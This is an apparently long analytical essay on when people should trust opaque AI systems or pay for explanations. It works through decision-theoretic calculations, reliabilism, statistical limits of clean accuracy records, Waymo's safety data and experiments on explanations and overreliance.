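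If *a* = 0.002 per pound and *L* = £1,000, again as an illustration, then *aL* is 2 and *e*² is about 7.39. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the certainty-equivalent loss is 500 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × 7.39), or about £31, compared with an average loss of £10. Halving the error rate reduces the certainty-equivalent loss to about £16, so an explanation that does this is worth about £15 to a risk-averse person and £5 to someone who considers only the average loss. If the explanation costs £8, it is worth buying only for the risk-averse person.

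Risk aversion can also count against an explanation. Suppose the choice is between an explainable model that errs 3 per cent of the time and an opaque one that errs 1 per cent of the time. Someone who considers only average losses would pay up to £20 per decision for the opaque model, while the risk-averse person would pay about £57 (£88 less £31). Members of the public asked about medical systems also often choose the more accurate opaque one. The explainable model would match the opaque model's error rate if its explanations revealed two thirds of its errors. That threshold doesn't depend on how risk-averse someone is, as long as the explanations cost nothing and never lead anyone to reject a correct output.

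So a risk-averse person has reason to pay more to reduce errors, but no particular reason to prefer explanations over other ways of doing so. A second opinion may be worth more. In the first loan example, the explanation prevents an average loss of £250 and costs £39 in all, a net gain of £211. If a colleague's review cost £60, caught 80 per cent of the errors and rejected no good applicants, the net gain would be £340.

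Whether an output is wrong can depend on a person's attitude to risk. In the pension experiment, OpenAI models given identical information about the products produced both a cautious and an aggressive recommendation. The aggressive one offered an expected return 3.1 percentage points higher, with volatility 6.3 points higher. Neither was a mistake, but each would suit only some savers. An explanation of the system's reasoning would help a saver choose only if she also knew how much risk she was willing to take.

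### When the error rate is unknown

The calculation also assumes that the person knows how often the system is wrong. Many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. This is separate from risk aversion, because a person may accept a known 5 per cent error rate and still refuse a system whose error rate could be anything from 1 to 9 per cent.

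Suppose a wrong output costs £1,000 and the error rate is somewhere between 1 and 9 per cent. A person who plans for the middle of that range expects to lose £50 per decision, while one who plans for the worst allows for a loss of £90. If a test then shows that the rate is 5 per cent, the cautious person's estimate falls by £40, even though the system hasn't improved. An explanation of a single output would help her much less, because she would learn little from it about how often the other outputs are wrong.

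In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared how 610 online participants responded to known and unknown odds. Each could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI system choose a personalised one worth 35. Using the AI carried a risk of paying 30 coins more in a later purchase. Some participants knew that this risk was 30 per cent, and others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent. The higher price would result from either a leak of participants' personal data to a seller's pricing program or, for the neutral group, a simple lottery.

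With known odds, about half the participants used the AI, whether the risk came from a privacy leak or a lottery. With unknown odds, 56 per cent of the neutral group used it, compared with 42 per cent when a leak would expose their attitudes to risk, time and sharing, and 34 per cent when it would expose their age, gender and income. Unknown odds deterred people only when their privacy was at stake. This is some evidence that an unknown error rate alone may not put people off a system, although the stakes were small, with 30 coins worth only 60 cents.

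The bet was favourable, since the personalised basket was worth an average of 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins. Erlei and colleagues attributed the refusals at known odds to risk aversion, but the exponential formula makes this hard to believe. A person who refused the bet would need an *a* of more than about 2.8 per dollar, and would then also pay $998 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000, which hardly anyone would do. Some participants may have planned to walk away from the higher price, as people often do when an offer seems unfair. Walking away would have lost them the whole 50-coin gain from the later purchase, making the AI no better than the standard basket. Whatever the reason, an owner should not measure people's risk aversion with bets of a few cents and apply the result to mortgages.

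Participants also bid for a label that would guarantee a safe AI system in a second round. Bidding more than 15 coins made no sense, because the standard basket was just as good at that price. Yet participants who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, while those who hadn't used it bid 13.6. The researchers see this as strong demand for transparency, but bids could range from 0 to 30, so random bids would have averaged 15.

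### Giving up on an explanation

An explanation can also fail because the listener does not understand it, and each further attempt takes time. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models this as a search. The explainer, which may be an AI system, knows *N_R* concepts, including the one that needs explaining. The listener knows *N_K* of the others. The explainer tries one concept after another until it reaches one that the listener knows, and then connects it to the new idea. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer explaining a diagnostic system to a doctor begins with the mathematics of combining many decision trees, when the doctor would have understood a comparison with getting several second opinions.

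In the simplest version, every concept connects directly to every other and the explainer picks among them at random. The expected number of attempts is then *N_R*/(*N_K* + 1). Suppose the explainer knows 100 concepts and shares four of them with the listener. In a random order, the four shared concepts divide the other 95 into five groups, averaging 19 concepts each. On average, the explainer therefore tries 19 unfamiliar concepts and reaches a shared one on the twentieth attempt. With nine shared concepts the average is ten attempts, and with only one it is 50.

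The listener doesn't know how many concepts she shares with the explainer, and each failed attempt should lower her estimate. If she starts out thinking that every possible number is equally likely, the first attempt has a one in two chance of success. The chance falls to one in three after one failure and one in four after two. She should continue as long as the chance of success, multiplied by the benefit of understanding, exceeds the cost of another attempt.

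In the first loan example, the explanation was worth £231 before its own cost (£250 less £19 for wrongly rejected applicants). Suppose the loan officer needs an engineer to explain the score, and each attempt costs £60. The first attempt is worth £115.50 on average and the second £77, so she should pay for the first and, if it fails, the second. The third is worth only £57.75, so she should stop if the first two fail, which happens a third of the time. With 100 concepts, she can still be 97 per cent sure then that she and the engineer have something in common that an explanation could build on, but she should stop because finding it would probably cost too much.

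This pattern changes when the listener is fairly sure how many concepts she and the explainer share. A failed attempt then mainly rules out one wrong concept and can make the next attempt more promising. Truong and colleagues simulated an explainer with 300 concepts and a listener who expected to share ten. The expected benefit rose before falling when the listener was confident in this estimate, but fell from the start when she was less sure.

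A confident listener can give up too early if she compares only the value of the next attempt with its cost. Suppose she knows that exactly one of nine remaining concepts is shared, that understanding is worth £100 and that each attempt costs £15. The first attempt is worth only about £11, but on average she will need five attempts, costing £75 in total, so she should start and continue until she finds the shared concept.

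Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because an explanation would take too long to find. They add that explaining gets harder as the explainer's knowledge grows, if the number of shared concepts stays the same. With nine shared concepts, an explainer that knows 1,000 needs an average of 100 attempts instead of ten. They regard the model as a best case, since real knowledge is less well connected and both sides in the model are honest and want to succeed. But the model is pessimistic in assuming that the explainer searches blindly, since a good teacher or a chatbot can ask what the listener already knows and start there. The model shows that giving up on an explanation can be rational, but it does not justify the word "inevitable" in the paper's title.

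A listener who gives up on an explanation can still reject the output or look for evidence of the system's past accuracy. Truong and colleagues recommend that AI developers build up records of that accuracy. If she accepts the output on trust, she can use it but cannot easily adapt it to a new case or teach it to someone else, because she has not connected it to anything she knows. An explanation is therefore worth more to someone who will have to adapt the output or teach it.

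### How people react to errors in practice

The formula for risk aversion assumes that people's dislike of a loss grows faster than the loss itself. With forecasting errors, the opposite is often true. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants, who felt each additional unit of error less than the one before. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people see a bigger difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two than between forecasts that are off by ten and by twelve.

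When each additional unit of error bothers people less than the last, they are willing to gamble on a perfect answer. Suppose a person's displeasure equals the square root of the error. A program that is always off by 4 causes displeasure of 2. A human forecaster who is perfect half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but causes average displeasure of only about 1.6, so the person will prefer the human.

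Among models with the same average performance and expected earnings, participants paid more for one that was more likely to be perfect. As a task became less predictable, they switched from the best possible algorithm to their own forecasts, even when they recognised the algorithm was better on average. Unpredictability lowers the chance of a perfect answer for people and algorithms alike, but participants still believed their own chance was better than the algorithm's.

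This is a mistake for someone who loses money in proportion to the error. It would make sense only if near misses were worth nothing, as in a contest with a single prize for the exact answer. Explaining the algorithm may not correct the mistake, because these participants could already see that the algorithm was better.

Higher stakes do not necessarily make people choose better. If an algorithm errs in 30 per cent of cases and a human expert in 40 per cent, using the algorithm avoids, on average, a tenth of the loss an error would cause, so its advantage grows with the stakes. Yet *When it really matters* (2026) found in a laboratory experiment that people were less willing to use a recognisably better algorithm when the decision was especially important.

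These experiments infer people's attitudes from their choices between forecasters. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured risk aversion directly in about 300 people, using a personality questionnaire and a series of choices between safer and riskier gambles. The participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, received an AI system's opinion and could then change their answers. By either measure, more risk-averse people were less likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice. They were no better at resisting bad advice, and their overall accuracy was no different.

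Risk-averse participants seem to have stuck with their first answer, which was risky because people are right only about 55 per cent of the time on this task. The two measures of risk aversion also often classified the same person differently. The questionnaire classified 35 per cent of participants as risk-averse, and the gambles 70 per cent. A bank that wanted to adjust its explanations to each officer's risk aversion would first have to decide which measure to trust.

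Haduong and Smith also raised the stakes by deducting 80 cents for each wrong answer, on top of the usual bonus for right ones. Participants spent 40 per cent longer on their first judgement and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, but their accuracy changed little. In the formula, this means *c* increased without an increase in *d*.

The pension savers in the experiment by Choi and colleagues also gave their own judgement too much weight. Of these savers, 27 per cent believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's recommendation, but this was true for only about 3 per cent. Savers with this mistaken belief revised their portfolios as much as others did, but moved less towards the recommendation. The researchers asked about the belief only after the decision, so some savers may have adopted it to justify their choice.

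### Can a calculation capture trust?

Páez cites a critique by the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone of the idea that decision theory can account for trust. Their paper *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) responds to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They agree that he would be right if trust were only the probability that a person assigns to a good outcome. But they see trust as a set of beliefs about the other party's competence, willingness and character, and the probability as a result of those beliefs. For example, a father who worries about the boy walking his daughter home asks his son what the boy is like rather than asking for a probability.

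The reasons for a system's errors also affect what a person should do. Suppose two loan-scoring systems are each wrong 5 per cent of the time. One relies on out-of-date income figures. The other's developer has tilted it to approve more loans because lenders pay per approval. An explanation that lists the applicant's income would expose many of the first system's errors but few of the second's. A bank that knew only the error rate would not know whether to ask applicants for payslips or hire an independent auditor.

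The best reply is that the calculation is for deciding whether to act on an output or get an explanation first, which does not require a definition of trust. The beliefs that Castelfranchi and Falcone describe inform its estimates. In the example of the two scoring systems, *q* is the same but *d* is different, so the formula gives different results once the bank knows why each system fails. The objection shows that *q* alone is not enough for the decision, but it does not refute the method.

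Castelfranchi and Falcone's model also supports this reply. In it, the ratio between utility and risk determines whether relying on someone is rational, and each person has her own threshold for accepting risk. Their *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998), on systems of several programs working together, already described trust as a bet and proposed ways to quantify it. Castelfranchi and Falcone disagree with economists mainly about where the probability comes from and what else a person needs to know.

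Evidence that people treat identical odds differently is harder to answer. In experiments in six countries, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (*Betrayal Aversion*) found that people are less willing to take a risk when the outcome depends on another person's trustworthiness than when it depends on chance, even if the odds and payoffs are the same. A defender of the calculation can add the pain of betrayal to *L*. This is reasonable if someone measures that pain separately, but if the defender adds it only after seeing what people chose, the theory can fit any choice and so doesn't explain why people chose as they did.

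The privacy experiment shows how to isolate the effect of a leak, because its neutral group faced the same odds and losses without one. Participants also reported feeling more betrayed by a leak than by a lost lottery. People can therefore feel betrayed when a machine is involved, presumably because they hold the people behind the machine responsible.

Some of the difference may remain after such adjustments. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, by Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, reports a trust game in which participants were paired with either a human or a machine that made the same choices with the same probabilities. Betrayal aversion and attitudes to unknown odds both affected trust, but participants still trusted the human less after the researchers had allowed for these factors and for beliefs about how others would behave. The calculation therefore does not fully describe how people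 come to trust. A loan officer can still use it to decide whether to read an explanation, provided she includes every loss she cares about and has a sound estimate of how often the system is wrong.

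## Judging whether a record of accuracy is enough

People usually estimate how often an opaque system is wrong from a record of past cases in which someone compared its output with the truth. A loan officer may know that 95 of the last 100 scores were right without knowing anything about how the system produced them. Whether such a record is enough is an old question in medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain.

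### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that if a doctor may prescribe lithium because it has helped other patients, she may also rely on a program because its diagnoses have proved right.

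They add that explanations in medicine have often been wrong. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying more often than the others. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

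Structural engineers, unlike the doctor, know the causes at work well enough to calculate whether a new design will stand. They know the forces on a bridge and the strength of its materials, so their explanation is good evidence that it will hold before anyone drives across. The value of a mechanistic explanation therefore depends on how completely people know the causes involved. Their knowledge of deep neural networks is much closer to the doctor's knowledge than to the engineer's.

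*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (Rozario and Čevora, 2023), a position paper from a consultancy, also compares AI systems with drugs. Patients trust drugs they don't understand because researchers test the drugs in stages and keep monitoring them after release. But a manufacturer keeps selling the molecule that passed the trials, whereas a developer may change an AI system every few weeks. Drug trials also usually track patients' outcomes, while many tests of diagnostic systems only compare the system's answers with doctors'.

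### What makes a process reliable

The argument from medicine has a counterpart in the theory of knowledge. According to process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a good cup that a bad machine makes by luck does not.

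Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A simulation involves far too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that a scientist is nonetheless justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

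- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that its results match measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see where they agree. Two very different simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy put the peak at almost the same time, but one had 5 to 10 per cent more people falling ill. Scientists therefore had better grounds for believing the timing than the size.
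- A history of successes and failures with the techniques that went into the program.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence on its own.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require that a scientist who appeals to one of these methods be able to give reasons for thinking the method is reliable. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

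In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) extended computational reliabilism to medical AI. They argue that explanation tools don't remove opacity, because each tool is another program whose workings the doctor cannot check either. This is a good reason to ask for evidence that an explanation is accurate. But they also list transparency among the signs of reliability and even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory does not require it. It would be more consistent to treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence, which a doctor may or may not need.

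Durán and Jongsma also separate believing an output from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. A record of accuracy can settle what they should believe about the risk, but they still have to weigh the harm of treating too early against that of treating too late.

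A system can score highly on a test and still be unreliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To check that it was not memorising the photographs, the researchers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, as it should have. Durán argues that the researchers still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing known about these supports a link to the distance between someone's eyes. The network had probably found some difference between the two sets of photographs that had nothing to do with crime.

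Durán therefore asks for technical performance, a sound connection to what scientists already know, and scrutiny by people outside the project. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes that when people and AI systems work as a team, complementing each other is a further sign of reliability. But Durán leaves open how much weight each kind of evidence should have and what to do when they conflict, so a hospital can use the theory to decide what evidence to collect but not to decide when it has enough.

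### Páez's objections

Páez objects to trusting a model on its reliability alone, which he compares to trusting an oracle "without understanding its mysterious ways". His main reason is dataset shift. He thinks people need at least some understanding of how the model works to be confident that the patterns it found will hold in new cases.

Understanding a model can give early warning of its errors. Someone who knows that a loan model depends heavily on overtime pay can predict trouble when local factories cut their hours, before any borrower has defaulted. A bank that keeps comparing scores with repayments will also discover the problem, but only after it has made some bad loans. Páez's objection is therefore strongest where the first few errors would do serious harm or go unnoticed.

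Páez is also right that a record of accuracy cannot show who is to blame. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses an applicant. A clerk may have entered an old income figure, the developer may have built a model that penalises part-time workers, or the officer may have used a score designed for car loans to decide on a mortgage. The system's accuracy record would be the same in all three cases. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could explain how a scanner works. Their example shows that a doctor can be responsible for using an opaque system, but not how to divide the blame between her, the hospital and the developer. An investigator could often identify the clerk's or the officer's mistake from a log of the data entered, the version of the system and the officer's action. To establish that the model penalises part-time workers, the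 investigator would have to test it on altered applications or look inside it.

Páez also worries that simple accounts of what a system does, tailored to what users expect, can mislead them into dangerous actions. Similarly, some of Rozario and Čevora's clients preferred the simplified explanation to the model's own, much more accurate output, and some mistook the listed features for causes. This is a good objection to poor explanations, but it does not count against someone who relies on a well-tested system and is content without an explanation.

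### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95 per cent confidence, the error rate is therefore below about 3/*n*. For example, 300 cases without an error support a rate below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1 per cent.

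The confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct limit. A system with a true error rate of 1 per cent would get through 300 cases without an error only about 5 per cent of the time, so a run of 300 without an error is good evidence that the rate is lower, though not that it is zero. A single error raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 per cent for 300 cases.

The cases also have to be independent. If a hospital tests a program on ten scans from each of 300 patients, a program that reads a patient's first scan correctly will probably read the other nine correctly too, so the 3,000 scans may be worth little more than 300 independent cases.

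Even a large number of independent cases can conceal a high error rate in one group. A system might be wrong for 20 per cent of a group that makes up a twentieth of the cases, but for only 1 per cent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 per cent, so its owner can truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy. To support an error rate below 1 per cent for the smaller group, a tester would need 300 cases from that group without an error. If she picked cases at random, she would need about 6,000 to get that many from the group.

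In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses this problem to argue against computational reliabilism. If a doctor and a program disagree, the theory seems to imply that the doctor should follow whichever is more reliable. But the program may be better across the whole population and worse for local patients or those with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to another. The doctor would naturally choose the group most like her patient, but smaller groups provide less evidence. If only 60 of 3,000 clean cases resemble her patient, the limit for such patients is 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

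### When the cases change

The same invented system can get worse without anyone altering it. If the smaller group grows from 5 to 30 per cent of the cases, the overall error rate rises from 1.95 to 6.7 per cent. Hatherley describes how a hospital could see this kind of shift when wealthier people move into a poor neighbourhood and bring different diseases and medical histories. A hospital may also replace its records software, so that the same information reaches the program in a different format. Or a celebrity's diagnosis may send many more people to the doctor worried about a rare condition.

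According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program from the 2010s that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. He concludes that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another, although he notes that reports found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. However, disagreement with local doctors does not show who was right. A hospital would learn more by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the program and comparing how long they lived.

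Developers often respond to dataset shift by retraining the system on newer data, but then the old record describes a system no longer in use. Hatherley gives the example of a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and gets a different diagnosis from the system for each. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, since additional training data can reduce overall accuracy or make the system worse for the group it already served worst. If two hospitals update their copies separately, the same patient might receive different diagnoses on the same day.

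An update can also cause errors even when it improves the system. People learn from experience when to accept a system's outputs and when to doubt them, and an update can make those habits wrong. Hatherley cites research in which the joint accuracy of people and AI dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as the people learned how the new version behaved. A published accuracy figure for the system alone would not show that drop.

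Some records are also selective from the start. A bank's repayment record, for example, leaves out everyone the bank refused. If 95 per cent of approved borrowers repaid, the record shows that the bank makes few bad loans, but not how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

### Waymo's record in 2026

The safety record of Waymo's driverless taxis is measured in injuries rather than agreement with experts. By Waymo's own analysis, the taxis travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had about 180 crashes involving an injury, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

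The comparison depends on adjustments to the figure for human drivers. American officials estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the figure to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo also adjusts the figure to reflect the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Other researchers can check much of this work, because the crash reports are public and Waymo lists the ones it used.

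*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes similar results from an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35 per cent, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Both figures can be right because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but anyone who quotes just one should say which crashes and period it covers.

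The average also covers very different kinds of accident. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, probably because a careful car can still be hit from behind. *Rise of the machines*, the paper on the IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40 per cent less often.

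Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. The 3/*n* rule, which works for miles as well as cases, gives an upper limit of 0.35 such crashes per million miles. The human rate there is 0.22, so this record cannot show that the cars are safer in this respect. Average human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of covering the same distance without a serious-injury crash. In Los Angeles, the cars had none in 67 million miles, which gives an upper limit of about 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

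A passenger taking one of these taxis across Los Angeles therefore has good reason to trust it without knowing how it steers. She has much less reason to trust it on a freeway, because the figures for human drivers in Waymo's comparison cover only surface streets.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem came back. After the ban, Waymo also paused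 its freeway rides in other states.

The order is consistent with the 82 per cent figure, because a car that drives into a work zone and hits nobody adds nothing to a count of injuries, however close it comes to the workers. The DMV was right not to wait for evidence from injuries, since workers would have had to be hurt to provide it.

Freeway miles alone would also be a poor measure of whether Waymo has fixed the problem, because the relevant cases are encounters with construction closures. If Waymo's cars met one closure every 10,000 freeway miles (an invented figure), they would have to drive 3 million miles to meet 300, and handle all 300 correctly to support the claim that they fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Waymo could get that evidence faster and more safely by staging closures on a test track, if they resembled real ones.

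### What to ask of an accuracy claim

Most affected people cannot carry out such checks. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that developers and the authorities using a system should have to demonstrate its reliability, because evaluating it takes statistical and technical expertise that people facing a decision cannot reasonably be expected to have. A buyer or regulator can ask them:

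- Who counted the errors, and can someone outside the company repeat the count?
- Did the testers compare outputs with what actually happened, or with an expert's opinion?
- Where did the cases come from, and which cases are missing?
- How many independent cases and how many errors were there in each group that matters?
- How well did people, or the method now in use, do on the same cases?
- Did the testers use the version that is on sale?

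Good answers to all of these questions justify starting to use a system, but its owner then has to notice if it gets worse. Suppose a bank expects 5 per cent of its scores to be wrong, checks 100 completed loans a month, and investigates if it finds ten or more errors. While the error rate stays at 5 per cent, the bank will have a false alarm in about 3 per cent of months. If the rate doubles, the bank has only a 55 per cent chance of noticing in any one month. Checking 400 loans a month and investigating at 30 or more errors would raise that chance to about 96 per cent, with slightly fewer false alarms.

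The questions about monitoring follow from this:

- How many outputs does the owner check, and would that be enough to reveal a doubling of the error rate?
- How long does it take to learn whether an output was right? A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.
- Does the owner record near misses as well as harm?
- Who can stop the system, and at what number of errors?
- Does the owner test the system again after each update, and warn users that it may behave differently?

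### When understanding the mechanism adds something

More testing cannot expose an error that is built into all the available data. A neural network trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in great danger. Tests on more records from similar hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. Only a trial that withheld intensive care, which no hospital could ethically run, could have exposed the danger.

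Someone could see the problem without opening the network. Its data recorded deaths among patients who had received the usual treatment, so it could not predict what would happen without that treatment. But someone has to think of this, and hospitals may treat dozens of conditions with special care. A doctor who reads that a model counts asthma as a protective factor will notice at once that something is wrong.

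Understanding also helps when the errors that matter are too rare to measure. If an owner can tolerate only one disastrous error in 10 million cases, it would need 30 million cases without one to support that rate. Engineers who know how a system works may instead be able to show that a particular disaster cannot happen, for instance because a separate device cuts the power before a machine reaches a dangerous speed. This is much easier for a simple device than for a neural network, so it often makes sense to have a simple device limit what the network can do.

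After a failure, a system's record shows that something went wrong but not whether a repair has fixed the cause. Waymo's cars might enter roads closed for construction because they fail to detect the cones, or because they detect them and then plan a path between them. Better cameras would help only with the first fault. Engineers who know which fault caused the failure can stage the situations most likely to trigger it and see whether the repaired car still fails.

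## Testing whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can reveal a mistake like the one about asthma and pneumonia, but only an experiment can show whether people notice such mistakes while working through a list of cases. Many researchers have instead asked people how much they trust a system with and without explanations. But explanations may make people trust wrong outputs more as well as right ones, so a higher trust rating does not show that explanations help people catch errors.

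*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which explanations that contained no information raised people's trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. It also describes a study of designs that push people to think for themselves, such as by making them wait for the AI's explanation. These designs reduced overreliance. However, participants did best with the ones they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by its users' ratings would have rejected the better ones.

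Visser and colleagues point out that work on explainable AI has mostly focused on keeping people from rejecting correct outputs, and has neglected their tendency to accept wrong ones. They also suggest that distrust is more than a low level of trust. A loan officer may rely on a scoring system in general while looking for reasons to reject a particular score, and a questionnaire with a single scale from distrust to trust can't record both attitudes.

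### What a sound test needs

A sound test compares people who see both the system's predictions and an explanation with people who see only the predictions. If the comparison group had no AI, researchers would credit the explanation with help that came from the predictions. Researchers also have to include outputs they know are wrong, and count separately how often people accept right and wrong outputs.

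Suppose two groups of loan officers each consider 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (out of 7) | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 8 | 15 |
| Overreliance | 40% | 75% |
| **Correct decisions (of 100)** | 80 | 77 |

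The explanation raised the officers' trust and led them to make three fewer correct decisions, but it did more harm than that drop suggests. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs £10,000 and rejecting a right one costs £1,000, the officers' mistakes cost £92,000 without the explanation and £158,000 with it. An officer who accepted every recommendation would make 80 correct decisions, as many as the officers made without the explanation, but her mistakes would cost £200,000.

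Accuracy can also rise for a bad reason. When there are only two options, the share of correct decisions is

*p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − w)*

where *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *r* is the share of right outputs that people accept, and *w* is overreliance. If *p* is 0.8 and an explanation raises both *r* and *w* by 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, although people are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The gap between *r* and *w* is a better guide. In the table it shrinks from 45 points to 15.

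People sometimes agree with a wrong output by chance. A person who ignores the system and guesses will agree with half of its wrong outputs if there are two options, and with a quarter if there are four. Researchers can account for this by adding a group that does the same task without AI.

The test also needs many cases in which the system is wrong. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50 to 30 per cent, researchers need about 93 decisions on wrong outputs in each group, and more if the same people make several of them. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, each group would have to review about 1,860 outputs to see that many errors. Most researchers therefore pick cases on which the system is wrong more often than usual.

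Trust ratings are still worth collecting, as long as they don't replace measures of behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, measured both how often participants used the system's predictions and how much they said they trusted it.

### The average link between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, selected from 1,305 search results. They found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22). The link is real but weak, since a correlation of 0.20 means that differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

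By the usual measure, about 78 per cent of the variation in the studies' results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Atf and Lewis's estimate of those differences implies that the true correlation between explanation and trust lies anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.4 in most settings. This is fairly consistent with Páez's claim that there is "no simple correlation" between the two.

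The average is also hard to interpret because it combines different kinds of studies. They covered systems from decision trees to deep neural networks, and explanations from interactive dashboards to written narratives. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Where the same people rated both a system's explainability and their trust in it, those who simply liked the system would have rated it highly on both. Most importantly, the correlation doesn't show whether people who trusted a system more accepted fewer of its wrong outputs.

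Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculation made little difference to them. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed that researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company.

### Two large experiments from before chatbots

By 2020 several teams had reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in nearly all of these studies the AI was much better at the task than the participants. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. They would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. In such a study, anything that makes people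 accept the AI's answers more often looks like an improvement, even if it doesn't help them catch errors.

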